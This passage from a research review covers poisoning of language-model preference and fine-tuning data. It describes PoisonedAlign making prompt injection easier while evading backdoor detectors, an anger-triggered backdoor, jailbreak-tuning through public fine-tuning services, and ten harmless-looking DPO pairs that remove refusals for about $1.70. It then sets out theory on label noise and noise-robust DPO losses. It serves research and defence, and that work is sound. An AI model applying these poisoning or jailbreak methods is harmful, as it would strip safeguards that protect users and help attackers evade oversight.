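| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
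| Gemma-7B-it | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The poison raised the score in all eight comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.33. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.39 both before any of this training and after training on clean HH-RLHF data, so the rise to 0.66 came from the poison. Scores for some combinations of user request and injected instruction changed far more than the average. When the user asked whether one sentence followed from another and the injected instruction asked for the sentiment of a review, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

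A looser score counts every response that follows the injected instruction, even if the model also does what the user asked. On HH-RLHF, this score rose only from 0.55 to 0.66 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the model trained on clean data followed the injected instruction, it often did the user's task too, while the poisoned model almost never did. So about 0.11 of the 0.27 rise in the strict score comes from following injected instructions more often, and about 0.16 comes from not doing the user's task.

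The damage barely showed on standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic, where the clean and poisoned models mostly scored within two percentage points of each other.

Shao and colleagues built the poisoned examples with the strongest of the five attacks, but the poisoned Llama-3 model also became more vulnerable to the other four. Examples built from one dataset worked when mixed into the other. Raising the share of poisoned examples above the 10% they used had little further effect.

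Supervised fine-tuning on poisoned example answers also raised the score. The increase was about 0.10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a third of the increase under DPO, and 0.17 to 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, the fifth model, which the researchers could not train on preferences.

### Ordinary poison did not have this effect

Shao and colleagues also adapted two earlier attacks and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HH-RLHF. One flips selected preference labels, and the other is Rando and Tramèr's backdoor with a fixed trigger word. Neither attack made prompt injection noticeably easier.

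| Poison in the preference data | Change in prompt-injection score |
|---|---|
| Flipped labels | +0.01 |
| Backdoor with a fixed word | −0.01 |
| Backdoor triggered by the attack's own wording | +0.11 |
| PoisonedAlign | +0.27 |

All four datasets contained corrupted feedback, but they differed in what the corruption trained the model to do. A model can learn to misbehave after a particular word without getting worse at distinguishing a user's instructions from someone else's. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that any corruption of preference data weakens a model in general.

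Backdoor detectors did not reliably detect PoisonedAlign. One of them, BEAT, checks how each incoming prompt changes the model's refusal of a harmful request. On the model poisoned through DPO, with a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 98% of the strongest injections but only 16% of the simplest. On the model poisoned through supervised fine-tuning, it caught 25% of the strongest and none of the simplest. It also caught 81% of the strongest injections on the original, unpoisoned Llama model, which suggests that it was mostly detecting the injections rather than the poisoning.

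BAIT, the other detector, scans a whole model for signs that an attacker has taught it a fixed response. It gave the clean and poisoned DPO models nearly identical scores, both above its alarm threshold. PoisonedAlign teaches no fixed response, so BAIT had little to detect. Shao and colleagues did not test defences made specifically for prompt injection, which might do better.

### From one secret phrase to a broad weakness

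The small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) is at the narrow extreme. It answers simple factual questions correctly unless a secret phrase makes it agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used preference training to create a broader backdoor. They wanted the model to answer violent requests whenever the user sounded angry, even if the user's wording never appeared in the poisoned data. They compared this with a fixed-word backdoor on six models, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers.

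| Poisoning rate | Backdoor | Triggers seen in training | Unseen angry messages | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fixed word | 71% | 48% | 24% |
| 1% | Anger | 69% | 72% | 24% |
| 10% | Fixed word | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| 10% | Anger | 86% | 86% | 28% |

The backdoor triggered by anger worked as well on new angry messages as on those in the training data. It also worked on angry messages about topics absent from the training data, and it still worked, though somewhat less successfully, when PPO replaced DPO. When the model refused a violent request, up to three angry replies from the user got a harmful answer 75% of the time.

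These figures are hard to interpret because the main comparison includes no unpoisoned model. The fixed-word model answered about half of the violent requests that came with unseen angry messages. Either its backdoor had spread to prompts without the word, or these models would have answered many such requests even without poisoning. The 24% on normal inputs also lacks an unpoisoned baseline, but it rose to 28% for both backdoors with ten times as much poison, which suggests a small general loss of safety.

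Six existing defences gave limited protection against the anger backdoor on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded on 76% of unseen triggers. The most effective defence, which merges the model's weights with those of other models, reduced the success rate to 53%. The other five left it at 70% or more.

In practice, the line between a backdoor and lowered adversarial robustness depends on who can use the weakness. A backdoor triggered by a secret word helps only the person who planted it. An angry user could set off the backdoor in Dutta and colleagues' model by accident. PoisonedAlign helps anyone who attempts prompt injection, including attackers who don't know about the poisoning.

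Researchers could distinguish a loss of adversarial robustness from a backdoor by attacking both a clean model and a poisoned one. If attackers who know nothing about the poison succeed more often on the poisoned model, the increase measures the loss of robustness. Any further success the poisoner gains by knowing the trigger measures the backdoor. By this standard, the best evidence from PoisonedAlign is the success of the four attacks that the poisoned examples did not imitate, because the strongest attack, which they did imitate, partly tested what the model had been taught. A single model can have both problems. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmful backdoors can degrade behaviour beyond the triggered output, and gives this as a reason for studying a harmless one.

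How far a taught behaviour spreads also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on data in which most examples taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as useful detail and dangerous medical advice. They added a request for the unwanted trait to these examples so that the model would connect the trait with the request. They then showed the model a small set of clean examples under many ordinary prompts. In all six setups, this made the unwanted trait less likely to appear when nobody asked for it. In an extension of the method, they tied the trait largely to a password.

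This agrees with Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean examples can teach a model to connect a behaviour with its trigger. If preference training works the same way, adding clean data could turn a broad weakness into a narrow backdoor. The model would then do better on standard jailbreak tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could still use the backdoor.

### Training a model to fall for a jailbreak

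*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) studied a different attacker, a customer who fine-tunes a company's model through its public service. The training is supervised. The customer controls all of the data and mixes harmless examples in with the harmful ones, mainly to get past the company's filters. In jailbreak-tuning, the harmful examples include a jailbreak prompt, and the customer uses the same prompt after training.

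With 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 (2%), the most effective version of the attack brought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic close to the maximum on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Most of the OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked kept their scores on a general knowledge test. In a related experiment, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests containing a known jailbreak before training on poisoned data and 4% afterwards.

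Even a prompt that does not work as a jailbreak could make the training more damaging. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave a harmfulness score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless style instruction, both during training and afterwards, raised the score to 0.7 or more. Such instructions had inconsistent effects on Llama and Qwen models, and Murphy and colleagues do not know why they can make the training more damaging.

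Murphy and colleagues found that prompts that worked better as jailbreaks on the original models also tended to produce more harmful models when used in training. This could mean that both attacks exploit the same weakness, in which case a defence against strong jailbreaks might also limit the harm from poisoned data. But few of the prompts had much effect on the original models, so the correlation depends mainly on a handful of points, and the researchers advise caution about it.

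Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned more bad behaviour from poisoned data. They used supervised fine-tuning on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, at poisoning rates of up to 2%. The poison was answers to harmful requests, politically biased text, or code with a backdoor tied to the date. A regression related each model's increase in bad behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the logarithm of its size. If the logarithm is natural, the fit implies that a model with ten times as many parameters learned about 0.15 more harmfulness, 0.09 more bias and 0.06 more backdoor behaviour, though the backdoor result was not statistically significant.

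The Gemma-2 models were an exception to the trend. Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that larger Gemma-2 models learn less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. But the smallest model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the pattern may not mean that the larger ones are unusually robust.

It is doubtful that this trend extends to preference training. Fu and colleagues' DPO experiments showed no steady relationship between size and vulnerability. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the two models with the best benchmark scores were the most vulnerable, but they compared only four models of similar size. Bowen and colleagues also tested their models mainly on plain harmful requests, so their results show how quickly refusals disappear, not whether larger models become easier to jailbreak.

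### Ten harmless preference pairs

In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) weakened models through preference training with ten pairs that, unlike the poison described so far, contained nothing harmful. The prompts were everyday requests, and each label correctly favoured a helpful answer over a needless refusal.

After this training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests on a standard test, about five times its original rate. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, about eleven times its original rate. The training cost $1.70 for each model. A single pair could have a large effect on open models. Yoon and colleagues also used five language models to check the data for malicious intent, and these almost never flagged it.

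The models already gave the helpful answers a high probability, so the easiest way to widen the DPO margin was to make the rejected refusals less likely. This also made refusals to harmful requests less likely, even though the training data contained no harmful requests. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the rejected refusals with other text, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers was only 21%.

Wu and colleagues suggested that the same property of the loss protected their models from a backdoor. But it directly helps an attacker who only wants to stop the model from refusing, because the rejected response is then the refusal.

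A developer could cause the same damage by accident. Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safe requests that it had wrongly refused, which is a sensible way to make an assistant less cautious. Needless refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4% of safe requests, but harmful answers rose from 11% to 87%. Most of their tests used plain harmful requests, so they measure the loss of refusals more directly than any change in resistance to jailbreaks. Still, an attacker has little need for a jailbreak if the model already answers plain harmful requests.

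### Would ordinary label noise do the same?

PoisonedAlign, jailbreak-tuning and the anger backdoor all use examples designed to weaken the model. Their success shows that corrupted data can lower adversarial robustness, but not that ordinary mistakes in preference data do.

Shao and colleagues found that flipping some HH-RLHF labels left prompt-injection success almost unchanged, but this offers little reassurance because training on the correct labels hadn't changed it either. The labels concern helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model apparently learns little from them about whose instructions to follow, so there was little for the flipped labels to undo. Jailbreaks would be a better test, because the model does learn from these labels to refuse harmful requests.

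A short calculation suggests how random errors might affect refusals. At the start of DPO training, every pair pushes the model with a weight of 0.5, and a wrong label reverses the push. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average push towards the correct response is

$$0.5\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.5\,\varepsilon = 0.5\,(1-2\varepsilon).$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the average training signal is half as strong as with perfect labels, but it still favors refusal. Random noise would therefore tend to weaken the model's learned refusal without teaching it to comply. A model with weaker refusal might be easier to jailbreak, but this needs testing, and longer training could offset some of the difference.

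The results are more worrying for mistakes that lean in one direction. Bowen and colleagues used biased text to represent a developer who unintentionally collects articles that favour one side, with no attacker involved, and models learned the bias. The direction of the mistakes also mattered when Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced sorting errors into their data. Mistaking examples with the unwanted trait for clean ones made the trait appear under many more prompts, while the opposite mistake had little effect. Neither experiment used preference training or measured jailbreaks.

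Preference data can also affect safety when its labels are sound. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models on different sets of responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The models gave the fewest harmful answers on a jailbreak test set when they were trained on pairs of their own responses, with a reward model choosing the better one. They gave many more harmful answers when a stronger model such as GPT-4o supplied the preferred responses, although scores on general tasks were about the same.

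Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in style. A simple classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's own, so the model could fit the labels by learning style and ignoring safety. The error rate of a preference dataset therefore poorly predicts how well the trained model will resist attacks. A model may still learn to refuse from a dataset with many random mistakes, while perfect labels may lead it to imitate GPT-4o's style or, as with the ten harmless pairs, to stop refusing. Among ordinary annotation errors, the one most like those pairs would be consistently marking refusals down, even for dangerous requests.

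## Why memorizing wrong labels creates adversarial inputs

Nobody has shown directly whether ordinary mistakes in preference data make a language model easier to jailbreak. There is a theory of how mistakes in labels could cause a similar problem in classifiers, which only have to put an input in the right category. If a classifier memorizes random mistakes, meaning that it reproduces the wrong labels on its training examples, those mistakes can create adversarial inputs. This can happen even if no attacker touched the data and the classifier does well on ordinary tests.

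### A wrong label affects its surroundings

Large neural networks can fit every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still classify new examples well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, explained how it can happen and why it may still be harmful.

A classifier that fits a wrong label gives the wrong answer at that training example, and usually also in a small region around it, which Belkin and colleagues call a basin. The size of the basin depends on how the classifier fits the label. In one of their examples, two classifiers fit the same wrong label at one corner of a $d$-dimensional triangle. The one that copies the label of the nearest corner is wrong in about $1/d$ of the triangle, while the one that blends the labels of all the corners is wrong in about $1/2^d$ of it. In ten dimensions,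 that is 10% against 0.1%.

Test results are good because the basins are small and a random test example rarely lands in one. But Belkin and colleagues proved that if every label has some chance of being wrong, a large enough training set leaves every input very close to a misclassified one. Random changes to an input will nearly always miss the basins, but an attacker can find them by searching.

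Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that wrong labels harmed small image classifiers only when the classifiers memorized them. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a network, and searched for small pixel changes that would fool it. With a lot of noise, the network memorized the flipped labels. At some flip rates it made almost no errors on ordinary test images, but its error rate under attack rose steeply. With very little noise, the training images were too alike for the network to memorize the flipped labels, and both error rates stayed low.

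In the network's internal representation, most of the successful adversarial images lay close to training images with wrong labels. The network had far fewer adversarial images after 20 training steps, when it had learned only the correct labels, than after 160 steps, when it had also learned the wrong ones.

Adversarial training seems to help partly by preventing this memorization. When Sanyal and colleagues randomized 15% of the MNIST training labels, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which had been randomized. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels would have been wrong, since roughly one in ten random labels is correct by chance, so this network must still have memorized most of the wrong labels. Adversarial training also tended not to fit unusual images with correct labels, which lowered accuracy on similar test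 images.

### A guarantee for any classifier that fits its labels

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a version of this result that makes no assumptions about the type of classifier or how it was trained.

Suppose inputs $x$ come from a distribution $\mu$, and $f^*(x)$ is the correct label, either 0 or 1. The training set has $m$ examples, each with a wrong label with probability $\eta$, and $f$ is any classifier that reproduces all $m$ labels. An attacker can move an input by a distance of at most $\rho$. The adversarial risk is the probability that some such move produces a wrong answer:

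$$R_\rho(f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\, f(z) \neq f^*(x) \text{ for some } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \rho \,\big].$$

Now choose a bounded region $C$ of the input space. Let $\mu(C)$ be the probability that an input falls in it, and let $N$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover it. Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 2 states that if

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

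then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk is at least $\mu(C)/4$.

The goal is to find balls that are likely to contain a wrong label. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the probability in $C$, so the proof uses only that class. It covers the class with $N$ balls and discards every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of the class. Together, the discarded balls hold less than half of the class, so the remaining balls hold at least half.

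Each training example from this class has a chance of at least $\eta/(2N)$ of landing in a particular remaining ball and having a wrong label. With enough examples, every remaining ball will probably contain at least one mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled example, where $f$ gives the wrong answer. These inputs make up at least half of the class, and the class makes up at least half of $C$, which gives the factor of one quarter.

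For example, suppose 100 balls cover all the inputs, so that $N = 100$ and $\mu(C) = 1$. If 5% of the labels are wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires

$$m \ge \frac{8 \times 100}{0.05}\,\log 4{,}000 \approx 133{,}000.$$

At least about 33,000 of these examples should come from the larger class. A ball that barely avoided being discarded then contains about eight wrong labels on average, and has a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing none. The chance that any of 100 balls has no wrong labels is at most 2.5%. The classifier might be almost perfect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could fool it on at least a quarter of them.

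In this theorem, the noise rate and dataset size matter only through their product, $\eta m$, the expected number of wrong labels. The example needs about 6,600 of them, whether they are 5% of 133,000 labels or 1% of 664,000. Adding correctly labelled data doesn't help, because the classifier still has to fit the wrong labels. Souly and colleagues' backdoors also depended more on the number of bad examples than on their share, although those examples all taught the same behaviour.

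### Why the guarantee is empty for images

The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem requires about $10^{784}$ training images. An exact count of the balls gives about $10^{548}$, but no dataset could be that large either. Yet label noise clearly harms networks trained on about 50,000 MNIST images.

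Paleka and Sanyal used results from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to check whether real images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Attacks reached an 80% error rate with 10% label noise and pixel changes of 0.004, or with 70% noise and changes of 0.001. If the images varied in $k$ dimensions, the theorem would imply that $4^k \approx 7$, so $k$ would be about 1.4, which is surely too low for photographs.

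A stronger guarantee needs further assumptions about the data or about how real models fit wrong labels, because a classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still be robust. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training examples. In high dimensions, hardly any input lies near one of those examples, so an attacker can rarely use them. Paleka and Sanyal proved that such a classifier can remain robust even when the training set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

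Neural networks probably fit a wrong label by misclassifying a whole region, not just the mislabelled point. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with data that lie along a line in a plane. A classifier could fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line and whose wide top sits just above it. Ordinary inputs stay on the line and almost never enter the region, but an attacker can push many of them up into the top of the T. A few wrong labels are then enough to make a large share of the inputs vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that simple neural networks become vulnerable with far less data than their theorem requires.

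Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, did prove a result of this kind for linear regression. Their model predicts a number $x^\top\hat\theta$ from an input $x$, where $\hat\theta$ is a list of learned weights. An attacker who moves the input by a distance $\alpha$ can change the prediction by up to $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$, so large weights make the model fragile. If $R_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary error and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the error under attack,

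$$R_{\text{adv}} \ge \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + R_{\text{std}}.$$

When a model has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights can fit the data exactly. Hao and Zhang studied the smallest such weights, in a setting where the inputs vary slightly in a very large number of directions. The model can use these directions to fit the random errors in its training data, but it needs large weights to do so because the inputs vary so little there. Ordinary test inputs also vary little in these directions, so the error on them shrinks to zero as the data grow. But an attacker can deliberately move an input in these directions, and the error under attack grows without limit.

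The noise causes this. With perfect labels, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights, so they are never larger overall. Penalizing large weights helps, but under some further conditions, a penalty strong enough to keep the error under attack bounded makes the ordinary error shrink much more slowly. The trade-off can disappear if a few directions carry most of the information, because a model could then ignore the rest.

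Hao and Zhang's result doesn't require a mislabelled example near the input, so it avoids the impossibly large samples that the covering argument needs. They extended it to two-layer neural networks, but only to extremely wide ones whose weights barely move during training. The number of hidden units has to grow faster than the square of the number of inputs, and such networks are very different from language models.

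### Random, planted and human errors

An attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt should do more damage than chance. Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 5 limits the attacker's advantage. Suppose a poisoner inserts $K$ mislabelled examples wherever they do the most harm and achieves an adversarial risk of $R$ at distance $\rho$. Uniform random noise at rate $\eta$ then produces a risk of at least $R/2$ at distance $2\rho$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the training set contains

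$$T = \frac{2K}{\eta R}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

examples. The reason is that random errors eventually land in most of the places the poisoner would have picked. The logarithm appears because the last few places take a long time to hit.

The gap between poisoning and uniform label noise looks larger in a concrete example than Paleka and Sanyal's conclusion that uniform noise is almost as harmful would suggest. Suppose a poisoner makes half of all inputs vulnerable by inserting 100 wrong labels into a dataset of 2,000. With $\delta = 0.05$, uniform noise at the same 5% rate needs about 61,000 examples, around 3,000 of them mislabeled, to guarantee half that risk. That is 30 times as many wrong labels, and the attacker must also be able to move inputs twice as far.

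The poisoner in this theorem also wants to make as many inputs as possible vulnerable. Random noise is a reasonable substitute for this poisoner because both spread wrong labels across many inputs, but it is a poor substitute for an attacker who only wants to remove refusals and puts every wrong label on refusal examples.

Memorizing human labelling mistakes reduced adversarial robustness much less than memorizing random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained image classifiers to fit every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. They then attacked these classifiers and others trained on uniform noise at the same rates. Uniform noise reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that had memorized the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

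They suggest that people make most of their labelling mistakes on unusual images. A wrong label on a strange-looking frog affects few other images because few look like it, while a wrong label on a typical frog could affect many. Consistent with this, they found that the images people mislabelled were harder than average to classify without having seen them in training. They also built a dataset in which half the inputs belong to a few common types and half to a huge number of rare ones. Uniform label noise makes a large share of these inputs vulnerable, but if the same number of errors all fall on the rare types, a classifier can memorize them while leaving very few inputs vulnerable.

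Whether the errors fall on common inputs can therefore matter more than how many there are.

### Do reward models and DPO policies fit all their labels?

The theory assumes that a model fits every label, but preference training usually stops before that point. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes reward models that memorized so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the data. Cohere used a single pass for the first and larger stage of training, which had about 4 million examples.

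*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports a milder version of this in a small Llama model. On two public preference datasets, accuracy on new pairs was highest after one training pass, at 65% and 72%, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. In much longer runs on one dataset, the model appeared to memorize every pair. Reward models can evidently reach the state the theory describes, but developers have good reasons to stop training earlier.

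Stopping training early doesn't always prevent a network from memorizing wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues' network learned them last, but *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic learned them first, apparently because wrong labels gave a stronger training signal when every step used the whole dataset. Language models train on small batches, so this result may not apply to them. But DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label, so training for a single pass doesn't guarantee that the model won't memorize wrong labels.

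Stopping early could also keep a model from learning some correct labels that matter for safety. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models easily learned to favour long responses and responses that complied with the request, but mostly had to memorize the pairs in which people preferred a refusal or a short answer. A method that prevents memorization may therefore keep a model from learning some correctly labelled refusals, much as adversarial training failed to fit unusual images. However, neither of the datasets they used focuses on harmful requests, and refusals may be easier to learn where they are more common.

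Im and Li analysed DPO training that stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still fairly close to its starting value. Their theory predicts that the model will rank new pairs almost perfectly, even with a lot of random noise, if the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart and there is enough data. The theory doesn't cover adversarial inputs. DPO can also fit bad labels, as it did in Wu and colleagues' poisoned models, but their poisoned pairs shared a topic, which makes them easier to learn than scattered mistakes.

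Those models also showed that a DPO policy can fit a label without changing most of what it writes. Suppose a label wrongly favours a harmful answer over a refusal, and the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to write the refusal. If training makes the harmful answer 20 times more likely relative to the refusal, the DPO margin is positive and the policy has fitted the label, but the refusal is still 50 times more likely than the harmful answer.

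A classifier that fits a wrong label gives the wrong answer by definition, but a DPO policy trained on one may only become slightly more likely to give the wrong answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the preference-trained models tested gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking.

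The theory should apply most clearly to a reward model trained on noisy labels for several passes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment that used five passes. With half of the labels replaced at random, the reward model still averaged 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. Its scores on safety questions held up especially well. But RewardBench uses ordinary test questions, and Sanyal and colleagues' vulnerable networks also did well on ordinary test inputs. Attacking the same reward models would show whether they share that vulnerability.

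### Are the errors in preference data uniform?

*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that many methods for training on noisy preferences assume a single error rate for the whole dataset. It instead treats each label as correct, flipped or effectively a tie. In *CleanRM* (2026), the error rate depends on the prompt and the response, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test with flipped labels that favour shorter responses. These are assumptions about how people make mistakes, and none comes with a measurement like the one for CIFAR.

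Individual examples suggest that some labeling errors are systematic. *RE-PO* (2025) gives one from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The response labeled better began with the correct number but then listed unrelated problems and solutions, some with wrong answers. A noise-tolerant version of DPO gave this label a confidence of only about 4%.

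Uneven errors can be better or worse than uniform ones, depending on where they fall. If annotators mostly go wrong when two responses are almost equally good, a model that memorizes their mistakes will sometimes choose the slightly worse response, which is of little use to an attacker. That would resemble the mild human errors in CIFAR-10. But if annotators regularly reward long or compliant answers, their mistakes will affect common types of request. The model may also learn a general rule from these mistakes, which it could apply to new prompts without memorizing any particular label. The theory of memorized noise doesn't cover that case, which is closer to the biased data that Bowen and colleagues used.

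### What is a small change to a prompt?

A small change to an image's pixel values almost never changes what the image shows. The definition of adversarial risk relies on this, because it compares the model's answer to the changed input with the correct answer to the original. But in a prompt, changing a single word, such as replacing "treat" with "cause" in a question about infections, may turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. A model that answers the first and refuses the second is behaving correctly, but the definition would count the refusal as a failure. Conversely, a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt while asking for the same thing.

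Counting replaced words also makes the required sample size impossibly large again. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and an attacker can replace any two tokens in a 20-token prompt. Each ball in the covering argument then contains about 640,000 prompts. There are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts, so covering them all takes at least $10^{84}$ balls.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but the theorem can also be applied to a smaller region, such as a cluster of very similar requests, which preference datasets may contain. If a single ball covered 10% of the inputs and 5% of the labels were wrong, about 5,900 examples would guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 2.5%, again with $\delta = 0.05$. The guarantee would still apply only to a model that had memorized the wrong labels, and only to attacks that stay within the cluster.

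Another option is to measure distance between the model's internal representations of inputs. Im and Li found that Llama-3.1-8B's representations of short statements about the same personality trait typically lie within about 17 degrees of their group's average direction. Covering inputs packed this closely might take far fewer balls. But an attacker can change the internal representation only through the prompt, so some nearby points may be out of reach.

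The theory may fit the reward model better during RLHF, when the policy acts as the attacker. Training adjusts the policy step by step to raise its responses' scores, which is much closer to searching for misclassified inputs than to testing random ones. If the reward model has memorized wrong labels, the policy could find high-scoring bad responses that ordinary test pairs miss, and learn to write them before any user tries to break the model.

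## Preference training that corrects for wrong labels

Checking can't catch every wrong label, so researchers have designed training methods that limit the damage from those that remain. Most of these methods change the DPO loss. They could make models easier or harder to jailbreak. A model that memorizes fewer wrong labels might have fewer weaknesses to exploit, but a method that treats surprising labels as likely errors might also discard some of the labels that teach refusal.

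### Two corrections to the DPO loss

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two ways to allow for label errors when each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The DPO loss at a margin of $h$ is $L(h) = \log(1+e^{-h})$.

Conservative DPO, which they credit to Mitchell, averages the loss over the two possibilities, that the label is right and that it is wrong:

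$$L_{\text{cons}}(h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) + \varepsilon\,L(-h).$$

Researchers who work on image classifiers call the same idea label smoothing. The slope of $L(h)$ is $-\sigma(-h)$, so the conservative loss pushes the margin up with a strength of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-h) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(h) = \sigma(-h) - \varepsilon.$$

The loss stops increasing the margin $h$ at $h = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Above this value, the loss reduces the margin.

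Robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, starts from a different requirement. Its loss, averaged over random flips, should equal the ordinary loss on the correct label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{rob}}(h) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rob}}(-h) = L(h).$$

The same equation must hold with $h$ and $-h$ exchanged. Solving the pair gives

$$L_{\text{rob}}(h) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) - \varepsilon\,L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

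and the push on the margin becomes $\sigma(-h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the second term is one third, so the push never falls below that, however large the margin grows.

| Margin $h$ | Ordinary DPO | Conservative, ε = 0.2 | Robust, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

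It may seem odd that the robust loss pushes hardest of all, even when the label is wrong. The reason is clearer for a large group of similar pairs that the model treats alike, so that they share one margin $m$ in favour of the better response. If a fifth of their labels are wrong, a fifth of the pairs push $m$ down. Under ordinary DPO the average push is

$$0.8\,\sigma(-m) - 0.2\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - 0.2,$$

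so noisy labels already stop the margin at 1.39. The conservative loss adds its own restraint to that of the noise, and the margin stops at about 0.75. Under the robust loss, the extra push from the correct labels outweighs the extra push from the wrong ones by exactly the amount that the noise took away. The average is $\sigma(-m)$, the same as for ordinary DPO on perfect labels.

If the model can memorize pairs one by one, label errors no longer average out. The conservative loss limits how confidently the model fits a wrong label, but the robust loss keeps falling as the margin in the wrong direction grows, and it has no minimum. Neither loss prevents the kind of memorization relevant to the theorem on fitted noise, because even a margin of 1.39 in favour of the worse response reproduces the wrong label.

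Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses by training GPT-2-large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews from preference data with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched DPO on clean data. This ranking matches the calculation for pairs that share a margin. When they applied the same corrections to a reward model and then ran PPO, the average rose from 0.78 to 0.87 with the conservative correction and 0.94 with the robust one.

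Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for policies with a simple log-linear form, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as ordinary DPO on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. That is 2.8 times as much at a 20% error rate and 25 times as much at 40%. The developer also has to know the error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is given in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

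### Losses that need no error rate

A symmetric loss avoids the need to know $\varepsilon$. For such a loss $\ell$, the values at $h$ and $-h$ always add up to the same constant $C$. Averaging over random flips then gives

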